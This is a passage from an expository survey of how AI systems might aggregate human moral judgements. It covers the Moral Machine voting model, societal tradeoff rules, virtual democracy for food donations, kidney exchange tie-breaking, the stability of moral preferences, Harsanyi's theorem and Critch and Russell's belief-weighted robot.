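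Conitzer and colleagues think that explaining this by player 2's concern for player 1's welfare misses something, because what he owes her depends on what she has done, and keeping everything would betray her trust. An earlier method by Letchford, Conitzer and Jain tries to capture this by solving the game, changing the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solving it again. In the selfish solution, player 1 keeps her $100. The method therefore makes player 2 want her to get back at least what she gave up, provided he ends up no worse off than in the selfish solution. She can then safely give up the whole $100. He receives $300, returns $100 and keeps $200.

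This method works only for two players who can see everything that has happened. Game theory's usual diagrams also leave out distinctions that many people find morally important. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it, in which case it will kill another. The diagram is symmetrical, so it cannot represent the difference between causing a death and allowing one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest labelling one action at each decision as the passive one.

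### Learning from labelled dilemmas

In the machine learning approach, researchers describe each dilemma by a list of morally relevant features, ask people which actions are wrong, and train a program to predict the answers. For a car crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a kidney transplant, they might include how urgently the patient needs the kidney and the chance of rejection. It is less clear whether a patient's past gift of a large sum to medical research should count. To find a method that works across domains, Conitzer and colleagues look to psychologists' lists of general moral concerns, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

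The two approaches can support each other. The conclusion of a game-theoretic analysis can be one of the features, and the program's mistakes can reveal what the analysis leaves out.

Social choice is relevant because people disagree about which features matter. Some think it wrong to lie to protect a relative, and others think it a duty. Conitzer and colleagues say that an AI need not settle who is right, and they briefly list three options. A designer could use the values of one person or group, let models of several people's values vote on the alternatives, or use only the values that everyone shares. The third option resembles Yudkowsky's demand for coherence and has the same drawback, since it gives no guidance where people disagree, as they do about the lie. Noothigattu and colleagues later built a system based on the second option.

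Conitzer and colleagues distinguish their design from Rossi's proposals, in which the system combines people's preferences with a moral ordering that is already available. In their design, the moral ordering comes from aggregating people's judgements about dilemmas. At least in outline, then, the people who label the dilemmas write the principles, but the designer still picks those people, the features and the voting rule.

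### When individual errors cancel

Critics had objected that a machine that learns morality from humans can never be better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues reply that a combination of many people's views may be morally better than any one person's, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out. They add that a program might discover general principles that nobody had noticed.

The claim relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If moral questions have right answers, and three people each get 80% of them right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time. Larger groups do even better.

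The argument depends on errors being "idiosyncratic", because voting does not remove mistakes that people share. Suppose one question in ten is worded so misleadingly that everybody gets it wrong, and each person still gets 80% right overall. The majority of three is now right about 87% of the time, and no number of extra voters can raise this above 90%. Voting makes things worse when most people are wrong about a question, as they were about slavery in societies that approved of it. If three people each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group will almost always be wrong.

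Conitzer and colleagues themselves give evidence of shared error when they discuss framing effects. People respond to the same dilemma in consistently different ways depending on how it is described, or even on the order of the questions. If the two descriptions are equivalent, the average answer to at least one of them is wrong, and asking more people will not correct it. Conitzer and colleagues say that a machine built to predict human judgement should copy these effects, while one built to make coherent judgements may need to avoid them.

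This claim is also in some tension with their treatment of the lie. Saying that errors cancel assumes that some of the disagreement is error. If both views about lying for a relative are reasonable, a vote between them is a compromise, and it makes no sense to call the result more accurate than either view.

### Exchange rates between harms

Some moral judgements are about amounts, like the earlier comparison of gasoline with landfill trash. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, favoured the median answer when there is only one such question, partly because it limits any single voter's influence. With several questions the medians can contradict each other, as they do here:

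| | Bags of trash per gallon of gasoline | Trees per bag of trash | Trees per gallon of gasoline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eli | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each person's judgements are consistent, but the medians are not. Cora, for example, judges a gallon to be as bad as one bag of trash and a bag to be as bad as felling three trees, so she equates a gallon with three trees. The medians equate a gallon with two bags and a bag with two trees, which implies four trees to the gallon, but the median for that comparison is three. Anyone who used the medians would therefore value a gallon at three trees if they compared the two directly and at four if they converted through bags of trash.

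*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) looks for the consistent set of numbers closest to what people said. The obvious method is to add up the differences between the group's numbers and each person's, and choose the set with the smallest total. The total is 6 for (2, 2, 4), but 5.5 for both (2, 1.5, 3) and (1.5, 2, 3).

A serious flaw of this method is that its answer depends on the units. If the three people count hundredths of a tree, all the numbers that involve trees become a hundred times larger, and so do disagreements about them. The method then adjusts the smaller number, which compares gasoline with trash, and values a gallon at 1.5 bags. If they count trees by the hundred, it values a gallon at 2 bags. The way people count trees should not affect how gasoline compares with trash.

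Conitzer and colleagues solve this by taking logarithms of all the numbers before measuring the differences. This is equivalent to finding the factor by which the group's number differs from each person's, then multiplying those factors together. Changing the units multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the factors stay the same. Although no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, Conitzer and colleagues prove that theirs is the only rule of its general type that always picks the median when there are just two activities and gives each pair a score that does not depend on the units.

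For Cora, Dev and Eli, however, the logarithmic rule produces a tie. With 2, 2 and 4, the factors for the three columns are 3, 3 and 16/9, which multiply to 16. With 2, 1.5 and 3, they are 3, 4 and 4/3, which also multiply to 16. Any consistent set does equally well if neither of the first two numbers exceeds 2 and the third is between 3 and 4. The rule therefore makes the group's numbers consistent but does not determine whether a gallon is worth three trees or four. Ties like this should matter less with many voters whose answers lie close together around the median.

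Consistency can also require overruling a majority. In an example from *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019), two of three voters value gasoline twice as much as trash, but one of the best-scoring consistent sets of ratios values it half as much. The paper also connects the problem to machines that make moral decisions. One person's choices might imply that a 20-year-old's life is worth 1.5 times a 50-year-old's, and another's might imply 1.1 times, but a system that ranks patients or crash victims would need a single set of ratios.

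A statistical argument also supports these rules. If correct exchange rates exist and people's answers scatter around them in a suitable way, such a rule picks the rates that make the answers most likely. But the argument assumes that errors are independent between people and between questions. Shared bias violates the first assumption, and consistent voters violate the second because any two of their answers determine the third.

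The logarithmic rule also leaves open what should count as a single harm. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman imagine splitting the harm from a unit of gasoline into its effects on the climate and on energy dependence. One voter thinks the climate effect is as bad as two bags of trash and the energy effect as bad as one. A second voter answers one and two, and a third answers one for each. The median for each effect is one bag, so the unit of gasoline counts as two bags. But two of the three voters think the total is three bags, which would be the median if the effects had not been split. Whoever draws up the list of harms can therefore change how bad gasoline is judged to be without any voter changing their view.

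## Letting learned models of people vote

Noothigattu and colleagues built the first working system in which learned models of people vote on moral questions. Their test case was a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which cannot avoid killing someone. They argued that a machine can decide such cases by combining people's opinions on similar dilemmas, even though philosophers have not agreed on the principles that should apply. The vote is a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the harm and the law does not settle what it should do.

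The designers collect choices from many people, fit a model to each person's choices and average the models into one. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the averaged model to choose.

### Eighteen million choices

The choices came from Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab set up to study how people judge dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each session, a visitor sees 13 dilemmas and picks which of two outcomes they prefer in each. In one dilemma, the car can either hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or kill its passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

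Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally, crossing illegally or neither. The other 20 count the victims of each type, such as men, pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. A 23rd feature is the total number of victims.

### From answers to weights

The second step fits a random utility model to each voter. This is a statistical model in which a person's choice reflects a hidden value for each option plus random noise. Here the hidden value is a weighted sum of the features. If x is the list of an outcome's features and β is the list of a voter's weights, the typical value of the outcome is β·x, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The noise follows a bell curve with a variance of ½. The probability that the voter chooses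 outcome x over outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as x becomes better than z.

Suppose a voter's weights are −0.6 for each person killed and +0.4 if the victims were crossing illegally. Killing one passenger has a value of −0.6, and killing two pedestrians who were crossing illegally has a value of −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that this voter will sacrifice the passenger 58% of the time. If the pedestrians were crossing legally, the difference would be 0.6 and the probability 73%.

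In practice the weights are unknown, so a program searches for the β that makes the voter's answers most likely. It maximises the sum of log Φ(β·x − β·z) over all of the voter's choices, where x is the outcome they chose and z the one they rejected. This sum has no local maximum below the global one, so the search is quick enough to repeat for 1.3 million people.

Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. Some set of weights will usually agree with every answer, and doubling those weights makes the answers even more likely under the model. The best-fitting weights are therefore infinite unless the programmer limits them, and Noothigattu and colleagues do not say how their program dealt with this. They do acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution,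 so that each person's answers also help estimate everyone else's weights. This made predictions on the Moral Machine data more accurate.

### One average voter

A car with a split second to react has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the third step replaces them with a single model whose weights are the average of everybody's weights. Ideally, this model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the individual models predict. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they matched the average value of each outcome instead and proved that averaging the weights does this best.

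In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the one with the higher score. If the weights are −0.6 for each death and +0.2 for illegal crossing, killing one passenger scores −0.6 and killing two people who crossed illegally scores −1.0, so the car sacrifices the passenger.

Averaging combines the strengths of different people's preferences, so it needs a common scale. Here, each person's preferences are measured relative to the randomness in their own answers. If two outcomes differ by one unit of a single feature, a voter who follows that feature 95% of the time has a weight of about 1.64 on it, and one who follows it 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.25. One consistent voter therefore counts as much as six or seven hesitant ones. That may be reasonable if hesitant people do not much mind which outcome they get, but it is harder to defend if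 they hesitate because they see how difficult the question is.

### Swap-dominance

As described so far, the fourth step only compares scores. Noothigattu and colleagues justify calling it a vote by proving that almost any reasonable voting rule would pick the same option from the rankings that the averaged model predicts.

The theorem relies on a relation between options called swap-dominance. Take any ranking with A above B, and exchange A and B while leaving everything else in place. A swap-dominates B if, for every such ranking, at least as many voters hold the original as hold the exchanged version. In this example with 100 voters, A swap-dominates B:

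| A above B | Voters | A and B exchanged | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 12 | C, B, A | 8 |

Suppose some rule made B a winner and A a loser. Let 10 voters in the first row, 10 in the second and 4 in the third switch from the left-hand ranking to the right-hand one. Each has moved B up and A down. If the rule is monotonic, meaning that extra support never hurts an option, B must still win and A must still lose. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now make A a winner and B a loser. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can choose B without also choosing A.

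The theorem covers every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and is monotonic. These include plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most rivals head to head. The theorem assumes that the voters' rankings come from a single random utility model of one of two standard kinds, including the bell-curve model above. In such a model, the option with the highest typical value swap-dominates all the others, so every rule the theorem covers makes it a winner, perhaps in a tie. The car can find that option by calculating one score for each.

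A second theorem shows that removing losing options never changes the winner under the Borda count or Copeland's rule. This consistency between larger and smaller sets of options causes problems in Arrow's framework.

These results are less surprising than they sound, because they follow largely from the assumption of a single model. Under that assumption, people share the same underlying values and differ only by random noise. The nine voters who chose between milk, wine and beer do not fit this description. None of their three options swap-dominates another, and different rules gave them different winners. Before the theorem applies, the averaging step has already removed the kind of disagreement that makes voting rules pick different winners. The averaging is therefore the system's real aggregation rule, and the theorem does not show that averaging is fair.

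### Tests on invented and real voters

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They checked how often the fitted models produced the same Borda winner as the true weights, with 20 voters, ten features and five options. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases when each voter answered 30 questions and in 92.4% when each answered 100. With 20 features and 30 answers each, they matched only 74.6% of the time. Moral Machine has more features and fewer answers per person, so its individual models are probably poor. But with ten features and 30 answers each, using 40 voters instead of 20 raised the match rate from 84.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that errors in individual models partly cancel out.

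They tested the averaging step separately. On invented voters, the averaged model's choice matched a Borda count over all the individual models up to 93.9% of the time, and the match rate rose as they added voters. On 3,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, it matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

The last two figures don't measure whether the individual models were right. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas, so this method could not test the learning step on real data. The figures also don't measure fairness, since a summary can agree perfectly with a vote in which the same people always lose.

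### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60% of voters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1. The average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The car picks the outcome with the higher score, so when two outcomes differ only in that feature, a weight of +0.2 leads to the same choice as a weight of +1. The majority therefore wins every such decision, even though 40% of voters disagree.

Averaging can also defeat a majority. If the 60% had a weight of only +0.5, the average would be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the minority would win every time.

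Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens when there are several features. They assume two groups, each with identical members, and give both groups' weights the same overall strength. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the angle between the arrows is 0° when the groups agree about everything and 180° when they agree about nothing. The average is a third arrow between them. The minority wins a share of the disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the two groups.

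For example, suppose 60% of people care only about the number of deaths and 40% care only about whether the victims broke the law. The groups' arrows are 90° apart, and the average lies about 34° from the majority's, so the minority wins 37% of disputes. The formula gives these results for other cases:

| Angle between the groups | A 40% minority wins | A 20% minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 39.8% | 19.6% |
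| 90° | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. It still does better than it would under a simple majority vote on each dilemma, where it would win nothing at any angle between the groups.

The results are worse if people report their weights strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that cancel it out. In the example, the majority could pretend to favour people who break the law by reporting weights of −0.67 on lawfulness and +0.75 on saving lives. The minority reports +1 on lawfulness, so the combined weight on lawfulness is 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0, and only the number of deaths counts. Whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing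 its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no stable outcome exists.

Visitors to Moral Machine answered questions about dilemmas and could not enter weights directly. Few could have known how other people were answering. Strategic reporting is therefore a greater danger for a system that consults a few well-informed people with something to gain than it was for Moral Machine.

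Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements. Taking the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives each group a chance of winning proportional to its size. It also gives no one a reason to lie, but it leaves a great deal to luck and ignores everyone who wasn't picked. The researchers doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and they want people to be able to discuss their disagreements.

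### Virtual democracy

When a decision can wait a few seconds and concerns only a few dozen people, the averaging step is unnecessary, because a computer can consult every individual model about each new decision. Kahng, Lee and colleagues named this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). They developed it while working with a charity that decides which organisation receives each food donation.

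Without the averaging step, the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that usually give the same result on predicted ballots as on the ballots people would cast. They assumed that each voter has a true ranking and that a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order.

They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option's average score is well above another's on the true ballots, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Kemeny's and Copeland's, is not robust in this way.

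Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank A first, B second and eight other options below them. The other 45 rank B first and A last. A beats every other option by 55 to 45. Now suppose the program puts neighbouring options in the wrong order 15% of the time but never confuses options that are far apart. About 8 of the 55 predicted ballots will put B above A, so B wins the predicted vote by about 53 to 47. The program makes no offsetting errors on the other 45 ballots, because A and B are at opposite ends of them.

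The Borda count gives B 845 points and A only 495 on the true ballots. A few swaps between neighbours in the rankings hardly affect so large a gap, so the Borda count is stable here and keeps choosing B. Anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should win will regard this as reliably getting the wrong answer, since that winner is A. The theorems give a good reason to use the Borda count with noisy predictions, but they do not settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

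### Sharing out donated food

The charity was 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. A fairer distribution might mean longer drives for the volunteers, so the interests of the people involved conflicted.

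For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design a system for matching food donations to recipients. Of the 23 initial participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions. Participants compared pairs of recipients that differed in features such as their distance from the donor, the poverty rate among their clients and how recently they had received food. A program fitted a random utility model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they then chose whichever of the two represented them better.

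For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The participants decided how much weight each group of stakeholders should have. The system presents the results to a dispatcher as recommendations, and shows how highly each group ranked a recipient and which features made it stand out.

Kahng and colleagues report that each voter made roughly 100 comparisons and that the models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. When Lee and colleagues ran the system on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Participants trusted the system and considered it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had made decisions.

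This is better evidence than the Moral Machine tests, since the participants knew the work and the decisions were real. But the group was very small, all but one were white, and the people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. They planned to recruit more people from minorities in the next stage. Kahng and colleagues reported in 2019 that the implemented system was using the Borda count, though the published comparison with dispatchers relied on old data.

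### Choosing between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's moral judgements to choose between the tied sets.

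Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a kidney policy should and should not take into account. The characteristics people most often wanted included were age (80 for, 10 against), behaviour that affects health (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). Age had an advantage because the question mentioned it as an example. The researchers turned these into three features with two options each: whether the patient was 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features give eight types of patient, and another 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

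They then pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model now common in training language models on human feedback. It gives each type i a score pᵢ, and the probability that a respondent prefers type i to type j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The young, healthy, light drinker scores 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, so the model predicts that 1/1.236, or 81%, of respondents will prefer the first. The old, heavy drinker with cancer scores 0.003.

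The algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible. Among the plans with that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. In five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of patients, as the standard algorithm did, but it matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

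Noothigattu and colleagues object that the scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more a transplant for that patient is worth. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues accept this point. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, almost nothing changed, so the objection matters little in practice as long as the scores are only used to break ties.

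Pooling everybody's answers also means no individual models vote, and a minority's views can affect the result only by shifting the overall percentages. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), reused the survey data with a model economists developed for consumers with differing tastes.

Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and advised against using their scores in a real exchange. Real use would require more detailed features, medical advice for the people making the judgments, and a say for patients, donors and surgeons.

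### Volunteers, dilemmas and prejudice

Moral Machine's voters were people who chose to visit a website, so adding more of them would not make the sample representative. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which Swiss residents answered questions like Moral Machine's differently from people in other countries, so a worldwide average may not suit anyone in particular. Noothigattu and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but they do discuss the related worry that users were badly informed or answered carelessly. They reply that much of this noise cancels out when one combines so many people's answers. As with the moral mistakes discussed earlier, combining answers does not correct a bias that most visitors share.

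Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that the dilemmas are artificial. Visitors learn the victims' sex and profession, which perhaps nobody should use to decide who dies, but not how likely each person is to be hurt or how badly. They regard these as faults of a first version rather than of the approach, and point to the food project, where the voters were well informed and thought carefully about their answers. That is a fair reply for choices people make regularly, but no stakeholders have experience in choosing whom a car should kill.

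*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that such systems commit the naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring what is right from what people think or want. If a culture assigns less value to members of a racial minority, the averaged model will do the same. This is harmless if the system only describes the culture, but its designers presumably want the car to behave ethically. The paper also rejects the defence that the system maximises utility, because people may answer from prejudice or personal desire rather than from an estimate of the general good.

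Noothigattu and colleagues answer that, without agreement on the correct principles, the best substitute is an approximation that society accepts. They would let lawmakers and ethicists add principles over time, and use the vote only where the principles give no answer. This would deal with the racist culture if somebody writes the right principle first. Freedman and colleagues instead leave out features that most people consider irrelevant, such as race, but admit that subtler forms of bias can remain. Both remedies require someone to decide which opinions to exclude, and that person needs a moral reason that does not come from the vote.

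### Whether people's moral choices are stable

All of these systems question people on a few occasions and then use the resulting models for much longer, which makes sense only if people would give roughly the same answers later. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking groups of 30 and 82 people about kidney patients, repeating some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

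Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

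People sometimes answer the same question differently, which limits how accurate any model can be. A program that knew everybody's usual answer would still be wrong 6% to 20% of the time. If the food charity's voters changed their answers about as often, models that were right about 90% of the time were already close to the best possible.

Random utility models allow for some inconsistency, predicting that people will waver most when two options have nearly equal value. Keswani and colleagues did find that people changed their answers more often in harder cases. But the models also assume that a person's weights stay fixed. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but people differed widely. About 150 participants were stable in both their answers and their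 fitted models, and about as many were unstable in both. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one, and those for the unstable group usually became less accurate over time.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Keswani and others published a set of interviews earlier the same year in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered. Over the larger study's sessions, many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a designer should use their later answers, or they may have been tired, and then the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers cannot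 distinguish these explanations by looking only at people's choices, and also need to ask for their reasons.

Views may change more over years than they did over the study's two weeks. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions may be steadier. In a vote among many people, random changes largely cancel out, so instability matters more if many people's views move the same way, because the models will then keep voting for opinions those people no longer hold.

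## Serving several people through a weighted sum of their utilities

A machine that knew people's utilities could add them up instead of having learned models of those people vote. The best-known argument for doing so is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He proved that if a group's choices between gambles are consistent and never go against what all its members prefer, the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 2017 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell adapted the theorem to an AI system whose principals (the people it acts for) disagree about facts as well as goals.

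### Harsanyi's theorem

A person obeys expected utility theory if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four conditions that guarantee this. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons never form a cycle. Adding the same chance of a third gamble to both does not change which is better. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

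The theory also provides a way to measure utility. Bob's favourite dinner gets a utility of 1 and his least favourite gets 0. If he is indifferent between soup for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of his favourite and a 30% chance of his least favourite, soup has a utility of 0.7.

Harsanyi assumed that every member of the group obeys this theory and that the group does too. He also assumed a Pareto principle for gambles: if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility for any outcome is

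U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every outcome. This version allows weights of zero or below. They must all be positive if the group also prefers any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because Harsanyi considers one fixed set of people's preferences and does not ask for a rule that handles every profile.

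Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Suppose a robot serves Alice and Bob, whose utilities each run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Write (a, b) for an outcome with utility a for Alice and b for Bob, and let the group's utility be 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | (a, b) | (0, 0) |
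| Second gamble | (a, 0) | (0, b) |

Alice has an even chance of a or 0 in both gambles, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent too, so the group is as well. The group's utility for (a, b) therefore equals its utility for (a, 0) plus its utility for (0, b).

Alice is also indifferent between a utility of a for certain and her best outcome with probability a. If Bob gets 0 either way, the group must be indifferent too, so its utility for (a, 0) is a times its utility for (1, 0). If we call the group's utility for (1, 0) Alice's weight, w, and its utility for (0, 1) Bob's weight, v, then its utility for (a, b) is wa + vb.

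The proof assumes that any outcome for Alice can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this without saying so, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Later proofs avoid the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit. Real groups will not follow the Pareto principle perfectly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations still leave the group's utility close to a weighted sum.

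People who care about equality can object to the comparison of the two coin tosses. If a and b are equal, the first toss always treats Alice and Bob alike, while the second always leaves one of them with the worst outcome. An outsider might prefer the first, even though neither Alice nor Bob does. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay that applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that intuitions about sharing out goods are a poor guide to sharing out utility. This is a good reply for money or food, where each extra unit usually adds less utility than the last, so a sum of utilities already favours sharing. It is less convincing here because the numbers are already utilities.

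### Weights and scales

The theorem does not determine the weights. If the robot can give only one of its principals their best outcome, it will choose Alice if w is larger than v and Bob if w is smaller. Even "equal weights" is undefined until someone chooses a common scale for the utilities, a difficulty that also arose in the arguments over CEV.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this criticism and suggests adding up people's choice probabilities instead of their utilities, which requires no common scale. If Alice would choose the beach 80% of the time and Bob 30%, a planner who weights them equally chooses it 55% of the time. But if neither Alice nor Bob ever varies their choice, the planner just picks one of them at random and does what that person wants.

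Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a sympathetic observer who must choose for the group and has an equal chance of being anyone in it. In a group of ten, each person's life then counts for a tenth. However, the observer has to compare being Alice with soup to being Bob with stew, which again requires a common scale. Harsanyi thought a rational and impartial person must act as if they could make such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if they had a probability for everything.

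Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that utilities measured through gambles need not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other none, the total is only 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities then gives priority to whoever is worse off, which is not what utilitarians recommend. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance, arguing that if a utilitarian can extend their ranking of outcomes that involve no risk to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem ranks those outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian's own sum. A designer can use the formula whoever is right, but it may not maximise total well-being.

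### A cake and a weather forecast

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) wanted to make it easier for people to share an AI system. He had in mind two nations that might each rush to build a powerful AI if they could not agree on what a joint one should do. They would probably have different beliefs about the world as well as different goals, and Harsanyi's formula doesn't allow for different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the problem with two people who disagree about what colour a cake will be.

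Suppose Alice thinks rain tomorrow is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. Their robot has one cake to give away, and neither of them cares about the weather for its own sake. For each of them a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it promises the cake to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't, each expects a 90% chance of a whole cake, worth 27, so both prefer the second policy.

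A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot follow this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two-thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one-third, Bob always gets it. In between, the robot always cuts the cake in half. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob expects at most 20. The weather never affects what the cake is worth to either of them, so the robot has no reason to take it into account.

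Critch and Russell's solution is to let the weights change. The robot multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal gave in advance to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. That is 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, so she gets the whole cake:

| After rain, the robot gives | Alice's part of the sum | Bob's part | Total |
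| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole cake to Alice | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Half to each | 0.45 × 20 = 9 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| The whole cake to Bob | 0 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

In general, let h be everything the robot has done and seen so far. The robot should choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(h) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(h) · E₂[U₂],

with a further term for each further principal. Here w₁ is the first principal's starting weight, and P₁(h) is the probability that this principal would have given to the robot's observations, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that the same principal, knowing h, expects from the action. If everybody has the same beliefs, the probabilities are all equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum.

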